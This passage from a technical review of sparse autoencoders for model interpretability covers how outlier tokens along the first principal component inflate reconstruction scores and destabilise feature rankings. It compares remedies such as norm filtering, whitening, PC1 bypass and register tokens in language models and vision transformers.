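Other research warns against dismissing features just because they look like artifacts of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on a late layer of Gemma-2-2B and identified its dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features did not have this effect.

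They also found that some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and that others affect how uncertain the model's next prediction is. In total, they could explain less than half of the dense features.

Many dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one for the positive side of a line and one for the negative side. One pair reconstructed most of PC1, with cosines above 0.75. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding of two canonical features in Gemma-2-2B, since the aligned solution is an opposite pair along PC1 when PC1's coefficient can be positive or negative.

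The retraining test shows that dense features respond to something real in the activations, but it can't show that their individual directions are the ones the network uses. Features that only tile PC1 would give the same result, because PC1 is real and removing it leaves nothing to tile. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that, because dense features are so often active together, an SAE may find the right subspace but describe it with the wrong directions.

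Tiles and dense features also overlap only partly. Delisle and Tan's counts imply that the average PC1-aligned feature is active on about 4% of ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and about 25% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of these features in GPT-2 are probably not dense. A filter that removes dense features would therefore miss most tiles in GPT-2, and in any model it could discard useful features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the unstable features, though different in each run, covered much the same subspace. To test whether this could happen without noise in the data, they built artificial data from 80 directions spread over 32 dimensions and 20 directions confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs consistently found the plane but usually chose different directions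 within it. This instability resembles the tiling of PC1, where different sets of parts can add up to the same sum.

The subspaces spanned by the features most aligned with PC1 agree only partly from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan compared these subspaces on a scale where 1 means identical. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces, and GPT-2 scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces.

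Gerasimov and colleagues also report that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. This and the finding that the most important features are the least stable can both be true, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from the stable and unstable groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of a ranking. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries had about 65 tiles. If the dictionaries in the other study had a similar number, tiles made up only about 4% of the roughly 1,600 unstable features, and removing a random sample would reveal little about them.

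PC1 may also have been weaker in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their TopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained more than 99% at a nearby layer of the same model. This suggests that the outlier signal was a much smaller part of what Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs had to reconstruct.

Removing the influence of PC1 would not make a whole dictionary reproducible. Even with the strongest penalty in the GPT-2 experiment, 43% of features had no match in another run. More training doesn't eliminate the instability either, since Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of features unstable after 10 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues suggest that instability also arises because a single pass through an encoder gives inaccurate activations, and training then adjusts the directions to fit them. Their method instead optimises the activations separately for each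 token. Averaged over two vision and two language models, it improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% relative to the average of six kinds of SAE.

### The untested case of vision transformers

No published experiment has shown that the top-ranked features of a vision transformer's SAE are less reproducible than the rest. Delisle and Tan compared whole dictionaries for DINOv2-base across seeds but did not rank the features by importance. All the evidence on tiles, the L1 penalty and replacement rules comes from language models.

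There is reason to expect a similar effect in vision SAEs, because the proof applies to any model with a strong signal along one direction, and PC1 also dominates the DINOv2-base activations. Vision SAEs often use BatchTopK, and BatchTopK SAEs had unstable top features in the language models where PC1 dominated.

But the effect could be weaker in vision transformers than in GPT-2. Outliers in Ro and colleagues' DINOv2-base SAE activated only 7 features on average, compared with the 63 PC1-aligned features on GPT-2's outliers. Seven is still enough for tiling, although nobody has reported how closely those features align with PC1. The harm from ablation may also differ, because an image classifier depends on a summary of the whole image, while a language model makes a prediction at every token.

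The missing experiment is to train at least two SAEs on the same layer from different seeds and rank each SAE's features by how much classification performance drops when they are individually set to zero. The fraction of top-50 features the SAEs share could then be compared with the fraction shared across the whole dictionary. Repeating the ranking with random positive draws would show whether any instability comes from broken cancellation.

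## Filtering, rescaling or splitting the activations before training

Inflated scores and unstable rankings both come from a few tokens whose activations have very large norms and share a direction, so changing the activations before training can help with both. The simplest changes are to leave out the outliers or rescale every token. These suit some purposes, but an SAE trained without outliers can fail badly when it later receives one. PC1 bypass removes only the component along the shared direction and adds it back after reconstruction. It has worked best overall so far, though nearly all of the evidence comes from language models.

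### Dropping tokens by position

In a language model, the first thing to try is leaving out the first token of every text. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance with and without these tokens, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
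| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping position zero is therefore enough only for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual start token. With texts of up to 512 tokens, it left Gemma's PC1 share unchanged at 70.79%, so the start token was probably somewhere else in most texts, perhaps because of padding. Filtering by token type is safer than filtering by index because it removes the start token wherever it appears.

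Training without the first position also stabilises rankings only partly. In GPT-2, it raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 40%, about the rate for the whole dictionary. The ranking still included the first position, which was absent from these SAEs' training data. Excluding that position only from the ranking, without retraining, gave 70%.

In a vision transformer, outlier patches move with the image and the crop, so a filter has to find them by norm.

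### Dropping tokens by norm

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on four language models after removing every token whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. They then measured content FVU both on tokens below the cutoff and on all tokens.

| Model | Below cutoff, standard SAE | Below cutoff, filtered SAE | All tokens, standard SAE | All tokens, filtered SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
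| GPT-2 | 0.136 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 76.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.221 | 1.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 | 0.195 | 0.198 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.278 | 0.343 | 0.323 | 253 |

Filtering made almost no difference to the reconstruction of ordinary tokens in three of the models, and made it worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. The first principal component still held about 95% of the variance among Qwen's remaining tokens, so filtering had not removed the problem in that model.

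The last column shows how a filtered SAE scores on the outliers excluded from its training. GPT-2's 76.9 is far worse than the score of 1 for always predicting the mean. The encoder is linear up to the step that selects features, so a token whose activation vector is 50 times longer produces feature activations roughly 50 times larger, and the SAE was never trained to reconstruct an outlier from them. Replacing the original activations with the filtered SAE's reconstructions raised GPT-2's loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE.

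Anyone who filters out outlier tokens when training an SAE needs to apply the same filter when using it. If the reconstructions go back into the network, the outlier tokens should keep their original activations. This is easy in a vision transformer because the norm of each patch token is available on every forward pass. However, the dictionary can't describe any image information the outliers hold.

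### Rescaling every token

Multiplying all activations by one constant doesn't help, because the outliers stay just as long relative to the other tokens. Dividing each token by its own norm does change their weight. With $\mu$ for the mean activation, the operation and its reversal are

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\|x - \mu\|}, \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \|x - \mu\| \cdot \text{SAE}(\tilde{x})$$

Rescaling gives every token the same length during training. But when Delisle and Tan restored the original lengths before scoring, the content FVU was no better than the standard SAE's, at 0.138 compared with 0.137 in GPT-2 and 0.222 compared with 0.221 in Pythia-1.4B. A variant that also subtracts each token's average coordinate raised the content FVU from 0.32 to 0.47 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

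A likely reason is that training no longer gives extra weight to errors on outliers, and restoring the original length then multiplies those errors. If an SAE leaves 1% of the squared norm unexplained on a token 50 times longer than usual, the squared error after restoring the length equals the combined squared norm of 25 ordinary tokens. This matters when reconstructions go back into the network, but less when the goal is only to find which features are active on ordinary patches.

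Naihin and Stambler rescale inside the encoder instead. An ordinary encoder scores a feature by its inner product with the token, which grows with the token's norm even if the directions match no better. They generalise the score to

$$\|x\|^a \cos(x, w_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$. Setting $a = 1$ gives the usual ranking, and $a = 0$ removes the influence of the norm. They argue that this matters for BatchTopK, because high-norm tokens can otherwise take too many of the places in a batch. In Qwen3-8B, their cosine-scored SAE reconstructed high-norm tokens at 0.55 times the original length, compared with 9.5 times for the standard SAE. That is a large improvement but still not accurate. Even with a perfect direction, a vector at 0.55 of the right length leaves 20% of the squared norm unexplained.

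One of the few first-hand notes from work on vision transformers is in the documentation of saev, an SAE library for these models by the OSU NLP Group. One coordinate with extreme values disrupted SAE training on a model called Bird-MAE. Training worked normally after the developers recorded activations after a layer normalisation instead of from the raw residual stream. They recommend this change, and also advise comparing a histogram of about 300,000 tokens' activations with one from a model known to work.

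Their fix is simple, but it changes what the SAE describes. The code records the output of the second normalisation in each layer, which is the input to the MLP block, so a reconstruction can replace that input but not the residual stream. This case may also be closer to the coordinate in MAE that was large in every token than to outlier patches.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It expresses each activation in terms of its principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

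$$y_i = \frac{v_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th principal component, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the transform from magnifying directions with almost no variance. Delisle and Tan set $\epsilon$ to $\lambda_1/10{,}000$ and reversed the transform before scoring.

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, whitened | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened |
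|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1365 | 0.1343 | 0.0043 | 0.0049 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.2214 | 0.2183 | 0.0091 | 0.0095 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1975 | 0.1999 | 0.0440 | 0.0491 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3233 | 0.1960 | 0.00040 | 0.00096 |

Whitening lowered content FVU in three of the four models, by 39% in Qwen, but raised total FVU in all four. The training loss no longer gives PC1 priority, so the SAE reconstructs it less accurately. By the figures for Qwen, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's remaining error lies along PC1. This error did little harm, since the model's loss was lower with whitened reconstructions (2.465) than with standard ones (2.505).

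The large gain in Qwen may have little to do with whitening itself. The total variance outside PC1 is only about $0.0012\,\lambda_1$ there, so at most a dozen other directions can have a variance above $\epsilon$. The transform scales the remaining directions by nearly the same factor, so it mostly shrinks PC1.

### PC1 bypass

PC1 bypass takes PC1 out of the SAE's job completely. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction with length 1. The method splits each activation into a PC1 coefficient $c$ and a remainder $r$, and trains the SAE on the remainder only:

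$$c = v \cdot (x - \mu), \qquad r = (x - \mu) - c\,v, \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \text{SAE}(r) + c\,v$$

In the earlier nine-token example, the mean was (1, 0) and PC1 was the horizontal axis. The outlier at (9, 0) has $c = 8$ and a remainder of (0, 0). A dog patch at (0, 1) has $c = -1$ and a remainder of (0, 1), while a lawn patch has a remainder of (0, −1). The SAE's input now contains only the difference between dog and lawn. The last term adds $c\,v$ back, which restores the outlier signal exactly for later layers.

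Delisle and Tan compared bypass SAEs with standard TopK SAEs on ten language models. The last column below shows splice cost, the increase in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Model | Top-50 sharing, standard | Top-50 sharing, bypass | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
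| Pythia-6.9B | 4.0% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Bypass makes the top features much more reproducible wherever they were unstable. With BatchTopK, the type of SAE common in vision work, it also raised top-50 sharing from 17.5% to 64% in GPT-2 and from 33% to 95% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding an L1 penalty to bypass raised GPT-2's rate to about 95%. Bypass did not make the dictionary as a whole much more reproducible, with overall sharing rates between 44% and 68%.

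The gain in reconstruction is large only in Qwen. Bypass has a slight advantage in this comparison because it stores the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 active features. When Delisle and Tan reduced the active features to 63, bypass kept 99% of its improvement in Qwen but only 68% to 80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms, for which a standard SAE uses nearly all its active features to represent PC1.

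The loss figures for splicing come from one training seed per model, and the GPT-2 figure looks unreliable. In a separate comparison with three seeds and fewer texts, GPT-2's loss was 4.114 with either kind of SAE. The improvement in Qwen appeared again, with the loss falling from 2.505 to 2.462.

Bypass helps only where PC1 dominates. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 doesn't dominate, top-50 sharing was 96% without bypass and 92% with it. Removing components beyond PC1 seems unnecessary. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing 2 to 50 components gave 74% to 90%.

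The same approach works for crosscoders, which are dictionaries that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, such as the same tokens at two layers. In four experiments on Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93% and lowered content FVU from 0.35–0.45 to 0.27–0.31. Giving each set of activations its own scale made no comparable difference.

### Whether the new top features are better

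Features that recur across runs may still be hard to interpret or useless for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tested for both problems, with mixed results.

To measure interpretability, they repeated the description test on the 100 top-ranked features, once with each of the two language models writing the descriptions. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Model | Qwen describes: standard | Qwen describes: bypass | Mistral describes: standard | Mistral describes: bypass |
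|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.669 | 0.743 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.722 | 0.586 | 0.699 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.742 | 0.831 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.751 |

Scores rose in the models whose top features had been least stable, but fell in Llama and Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, many PC1-aligned features are active almost only on the start token, which may make them easy to describe. Some of the gains also depend on an easy test. When the negative examples were texts that activated a similar feature, and Mistral wrote the descriptions, GPT-2's score fell from 0.629 to 0.619. Randomly chosen features scored about the same with and without bypass, so bypass mainly changes which features rank highest.

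The steering test used subject–verb agreement. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 features and copied their activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse. They counted an edit as successful if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if the model did not switch when the copied activations came from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed.

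| Model | Standard ranking | Bypass | PC1-aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.8% |

Five randomly chosen features also had a success rate of 0% in all five models. The standard ranking was therefore no better than chance in four of them, and correcting it helped substantially in only one or two. On the harder task of changing the name that completes a sentence, GPT-2 improved from 0.4% to about 10%, but no other model exceeded 4% with any ranking. In classification tests with a few SAE features, bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

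### Excluding PC1-aligned features from an existing dictionary

The last column of the steering table comes from a correction that needs no retraining. The correction is to compute PC1 from a sample of activations and leave out of the ranking any feature whose PC1 alignment (squared cosine) is 0.01 or above.

In nine language models, this removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the live features. The new top 50 features recurred in other runs at rates of 77.5% to 96%, about as good as bypass. In GPT-2, the average increase in loss from ablating one of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013. This drop makes sense if the original features had ranked high mainly because removing them broke a cancellation.

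Exclusion leaves the SAE unchanged, so the SAE makes the same reconstruction errors and degrades the model's performance just as much when spliced in. Exclusion is the better first step for anyone who already has a dictionary and only needs a list of important features.

More features exceed the 0.01 cutoff by chance in small models, because two random directions among $d$ coordinates have an average squared cosine of $1/d$. About 0.6% of random directions exceed it with 768 coordinates, and about 5% do with 384, as in the Small size of vision transformer. A higher cutoff would be reasonable there, ideally one chosen from a plot of sharing rate against alignment.

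### What released dictionaries did

The large public collections of language-model SAEs all deal with outliers in some way, though their reports give the matter only a few lines.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) left out start, end and padding tokens in both training and scoring. For a chat version of the model, it also left out the fixed text that introduces the user's message, because those tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) also excluded the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. Both teams multiplied all activations by one constant so that the same training settings would work across layers. They then folded the constant into the SAE's weights, so users can feed in raw activations.

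OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs instead normalise each token. Before training, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) removes activations with extremely large norms. It reports that these were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token, but does not give the cutoff.

Delisle and Tan measured total and content FVU for a sample of these dictionaries.

| Collection | Treatment of outliers | Total FVU | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
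|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | special tokens excluded | 0.12–0.29 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | special tokens excluded | 0.05–0.26 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Llama Scope | special tokens excluded | 0.32–0.42 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | each token normalised | 0.15–0.18 | 1.03 |
| Qwen-Scope, norm filter applied | high norms removed | 0.21–0.33 | 1.03–1.09 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | none when scoring | 0.06–1.10 | 4–220 |

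A ratio near 1 means that the total score is not inflated, but the score can still be poor. Llama Scope's scores are hardly inflated, yet its SAEs leave 32% to 44% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Excluding special tokens works less well in some models and layers than in others. In Gemma Scope, the ratio was highest at the middle layers, reaching 1.56 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

In the Qwen-Scope rows, the layer 18 SAE with 50 active features had a total FVU of 0.33 on filtered tokens and 0.23 on all tokens, even though its content FVU on all tokens was 20.8. A user who forgot the filter could easily miss the problem, because the total score looks better without it. Users of these SAEs have to choose their own cutoff.

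Text length also affects the ratio. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, the ratio was 8.1 on texts of 128 tokens and 1.5 on contexts of 2,049 tokens, probably because outliers make up a smaller share of long texts. Scores from a vision transformer don't have this problem if all images have the same number of patches.

### Choosing a method for a vision transformer

Norm filtering, rescaling, whitening, bypass and post-hoc exclusion don't depend on token positions, so they can all be applied to image patches. Whether they bring the same benefits there is mostly untested. In the one direct test of bypass, on DINOv2-base, it lowered content FVU by only about 3%.

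The methods that rely on PC1 also need a check that PC1 is the outlier direction. In a layer without outliers, PC1 may separate objects from background, and removing it would discard information the dictionary should describe. A simple check is to recompute the components without the high-norm tokens. If PC1's share of the variance falls sharply, the outliers were responsible for it. If the share barely changes, PC1 also varies among ordinary patches, and the images at its two extremes may show what it represents.

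Filtering and bypass also differ when outliers move between crops. The same patch of sky can be an outlier in one crop and ordinary in the next. With a norm filter, the dictionary produces features for that patch only in the crop where it is ordinary, whereas with bypass it produces them in both. Nobody has tested whether the outlier's features still describe the patch.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly address the reproducibility of the whole dictionary by pooling the distinct features from several runs into one SAE. On a language model, this produced more stable features without reducing the explained variance.

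| Aim | When training a new SAE | With an existing SAE | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what patches show | Filter by norm, with a cutoff checked at that layer | Leave outliers out when collecting example images | No description of what the outliers contain |
| Put reconstructions back into the model | PC1 bypass | Keep the original activations at outlier tokens | A filtered SAE that receives outliers can badly damage the output |
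| Compare important features between runs | PC1 bypass, possibly with a small L1 penalty | Exclude PC1-aligned features from the ranking | Much of the remaining dictionary still differs between runs |

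## Removing outliers from the patches with register tokens

Registers change the vision transformer itself, whereas filtering, rescaling and PC1 bypass change only the SAE's input. With registers, the large norms form on an added token instead of on image patches. In DINOv2-base, this removes almost all of the inflation in an SAE's reconstruction score. It is still unclear whether registers also produce a better dictionary.

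### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues add the registers directly after the patch embedding, next to the CLS token. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. It then goes through every layer like any other token, so it and the patches can attend to each other. After the last layer, the model discards the registers and outputs only the CLS and patch tokens, during training and afterwards. A register can therefore affect the output only through the attention it receives from other tokens.

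Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. A single register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those two tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy improved with more. In all their other experiments they used four registers, which add less than 2% to the computation. The public DINOv2 models with registers also have four. The best number depends on the kind of network. In a diffusion transformer, Wu and colleagues got slightly worse images with one register than with none, and the best images with 36.

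Much of the original case for registers came from object discovery, the task of finding objects without labels. LOST, a 2021 method, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, because objects usually cover less of an image than the background does. It then adds similar patches and draws a box around the result. On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST correctly located an object in 61.9% of images with the older DINO model but in 35.3% with DINOv2. Adding registers to DINOv2 closed about three quarters of that gap.

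| Model | VOC 2007, without registers | VOC 2007, with registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |

OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers, probably because its outliers had not been disturbing LOST. For this model, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors from attention. The artifacts were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, so the value projection seems to filter out the outlier signal, whereas an SAE on the residual stream receives its input without that filtering.

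The gains were smaller on tasks where a linear model makes predictions from the tokens. In DINOv2, registers raised the segmentation score from 46.6 to 47.9 and lowered the depth error from 0.378 to 0.366. In DeiT-III, both figures barely changed.

### Adding a register to a finished model

Many models exist only in a version without registers, and retraining them is expensive. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by redirecting the few MLP neurons that create the outliers. They add one token whose coordinates all start at zero. On every forward pass, they then change the activation $a_n$ of each selected neuron $n$ as follows:

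$$a_n(\text{register}) = \max_p a_n(p), \qquad a_n(p) = 0 \text{ for every original token } p$$

Suppose a selected neuron has activations of 40 and 35 on two patches of sky and close to zero elsewhere. After the change, its activation is 40 on the register and zero on every patch. The large values now build up on the register, which also receives the attention that would otherwise have gone to the two sky patches.

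The table shows how well linear models could then classify images, segment them and estimate depth. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 |
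| OpenCLIP B/16 | 77.4% | 40.2 | 0.603 |
| OpenCLIP B/16, test-time register | 77.5% | 40.3 | 0.595 |

The test-time register did at least as well as the trained ones on segmentation and depth, though all the differences are small. Jiang and colleagues point out that the DINOv2-L model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, which could explain its slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. The largest effect was again on object discovery. In DINOv2-L, the VOC 2007 score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for trained registers, but in OpenCLIP it stayed at about 31%.

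Jiang and colleagues also used attention maps directly to separate objects from background. The test-time register raised the overlap score from 34.7 to 40.0 in OpenCLIP but only from 38.3 to 38.9 in DINOv2. The DINOv2 model with trained registers scored 33.9, lower than the original model, although it labelled more pixels correctly. An attention map without bright spots therefore does not always outline the object better.

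One test-time register is enough. When Jiang and colleagues spread the neurons over as many as five registers, the registers' contribution to the other tokens in the last attention layer hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.985). The register's starting value also made little difference.

Missing some of the neurons is a bigger risk. In a large SigLIP2 model, Wu and colleagues found two separate groups of outliers in the norm histogram, and the first pass of the method removed only one. They searched for neurons again after that pass and redirected both sets together. An image generator trained on the model's patch tokens had an FID, a distance between generated and real images, of 7.04 before the method was applied, 6.66 after one pass and 6.48 after two. The norms are therefore worth plotting again after adding a test-time register, at the layer where the SAE will be trained.

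Wu and colleagues also compared registers with a form of norm filtering that leaves high-norm tokens out of the generator's training loss. Filtering raised the FID from 5.89 to 6.06, while a test-time register lowered it to 4.63. They conclude that the main problem is the missing local information in those patches, which a filter can't restore. However, their filter removed only 0.1% of tokens, or about one token in every four images, so it may have missed many of the outliers.

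### Dictionaries for DINOv2-base with registers

Delisle and Tan repeated their DINOv2-base experiment with registers, using the same images, layer and SAE settings. They trained and scored the SAEs only on patch tokens. To set up the test-time register, they ranked the neurons in the first nine layers by their activity on high-norm patches in 32 images, then redirected either the top 2 or the top 50.

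| Condition | PC1's share of variance | Largest norm ÷ median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Original model, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 57.2 | 0.013 | 0.333 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 18.6 | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 0.428 | 0.441 |

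With trained registers or 50 redirected neurons, PC1 is no longer dominant and the total and content FVU nearly agree, so the total score alone is a fair measure of how much such an SAE leaves unexplained. The close match between the two conditions is also good evidence that the outliers caused the inflation, because the 50-neuron version uses the original model's weights.

Redirecting two neurons lowered PC1's share of the variance from 96.2% to 75.7%, which understates the effect. PC1 went from having about 25 times as much variance as all other directions combined to about 3 times as much. If the variance in the other directions stayed the same, the variance along PC1 fell by about 88%. The largest norm, relative to the median, fell to about a third of its earlier value, so its square fell by about 89%. This suggests that the outliers were still there but much shorter. The score was still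 inflated fourfold, so it can be misleading even when PC1's share looks modest.

### Why the total FVU rises

Most of the rise in total FVU from 0.013 to 0.43 comes from a smaller denominator, the total variance. If the variance outside PC1 in the original model is scaled to 1, the variance along PC1 is 25.2, the total is 26.2, and the SAE's error is 0.0131 × 26.2 = 0.34. If registers removed the variance along PC1 and changed nothing else, the same error would be divided by 1 instead of 26.2. The FVU would then rise to 0.34, although the SAE would reconstruct the image content exactly as well as before.

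The remaining difference, between 0.34 and the measured 0.415 or 0.428, could mean that the dictionaries with registers are somewhat worse. Content FVU can't show whether they are, because it measures different things in the different conditions.

In the original model, the variance outside PC1 still includes any variance from the outlier tokens. Delisle and Tan don't report how much this is, but suppose for illustration that it is 20%, and that the SAE reconstructs that part perfectly while leaving 42.9% of the variance on ordinary patches unexplained. The content FVU would then be 0.8 × 0.429 = 0.343, which is the original model's score, and the SAE on the original model would be no better on ordinary patches than the SAE with 50 redirected neurons.

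Content FVU leaves out PC1, which is mostly the outlier signal in the original model. With registers, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance and probably reflects image content, so content FVU excludes a little of that content. The model with trained registers also has different weights, and its patch tokens may be harder to reconstruct.

A fairer comparison would use only patches that are ordinary in both conditions. For a test-time register, the raw squared error on those patches would be informative if their activations stay nearly the same. For trained registers, it would be better to put the reconstructions back into each model and measure how much the model's performance drops.

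### Why PC1 bypass barely helps here

In the original model, bypassing PC1 lowered content FVU by about 3%. This reduction is probably real, since it is several times the spread between training seeds, and bypassing a random direction gave no improvement (FVU 0.344). But it is much smaller than the 34% reduction in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B.

One possible explanation is that the outliers used very little of the SAE's capacity. In Ro and colleagues' SAE for DINOv2-base, an outlier activated 7 features on average. With two outliers per image and an average budget of 32 features per token, the outliers would use 14 of the 8,192 feature activations available for the image, or 0.2%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, PC1 took up nearly all the active features on outlier tokens.

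The small training set of 512 images is another possible cause. If the SAE's errors on new images come mainly from training on too few images, removing PC1 can't reduce them much. Training the standard and bypass SAEs on a few million different ImageNet patches would show whether the gain grows.

### Fewer features recur between runs

Delisle and Tan compared whole dictionaries from three training seeds, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7 to count features as shared. Registers also lowered the sharing rate, though we might expect a cleaner signal to raise it.

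| Condition | Shared features | Median cosine with closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8% | 0.395 |
| Original model, PC1 bypass | 16.6% | 0.419 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 25.3% | 0.453 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 13.8% | 0.466 |
| Trained registers | 15.9% | 0.479 |

The median and the percentage shared can move in opposite directions because the median depends on the middle of the distribution and the percentage shared depends on its upper end. If five features have closest matches of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 and 40% are shared. If the values are 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the median rises to 0.5 but none are shared. With registers, the typical feature has a somewhat better match, but fewer features have a close match.

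The drop in sharing seems to come from removing PC1, because bypass alone causes most of it without changing the model. PC1 may have made some features look more alike than they were. If two features both have a squared cosine of $a$ with PC1, on the same side, and the rest of their directions has a cosine of $r$, then their overall cosine is

$$a + (1 - a)\,r$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, this is 0.7, so the features just reach the threshold even though their parts outside PC1 match poorly. If this explains the drop, the lower rate is more accurate.

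A problem with this explanation is that it requires many PC1-aligned features. The difference of 12 percentage points corresponds to about 750 of the 6,144 features, whereas the language-model dictionaries had at most about a hundred tiles. But the vision SAEs were trained differently, with feature directions that had length 1 only at the start. Large errors along PC1 could therefore have pulled many directions towards it early in training, but this is speculation. Removing PC1 from the finished dictionaries' directions and matching them again would test the explanation without retraining.

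Another hypothesis is that an SAE without PC1 divides the image content more finely. Different runs might then find overlapping but not identical features, such as slightly different kinds of grass texture, which would produce many moderate matches and few close ones.

The rise in the median may have a separate cause. Redirecting two neurons produced most of the rise but little of the drop in sharing, while bypass did the reverse. Shrinking the outliers in the model might therefore make typical features more similar across runs, even while PC1 still dominates. These patterns come from three seeds and one small set of images, so they are only a starting point for further experiments. They also provide little evidence about the most important features, since Delisle and Tan did not rank the features of these SAEs.

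### What registers leave in place

Darcet and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens in their DINOv2 model with registers were all registers. A test-time register also takes on the large values, so in both cases an SAE that trains on every token still receives them. If an image has 256 patches and four registers with ten times the usual norm, the registers contribute 400 of 656 units of squared norm, or 61%. Fel and colleagues' dictionary covers the registers as well as the patches, so a single score for it could still be inflated.

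The simplest solution is to train and score the SAE on patch tokens only, as Delisle and Tan did. If the reconstructions go back into the model, the registers should keep their original activations. Jiang and colleagues tested a constant key and value in OpenCLIP, which would remove the large norms from every token, but they describe that method as preliminary.

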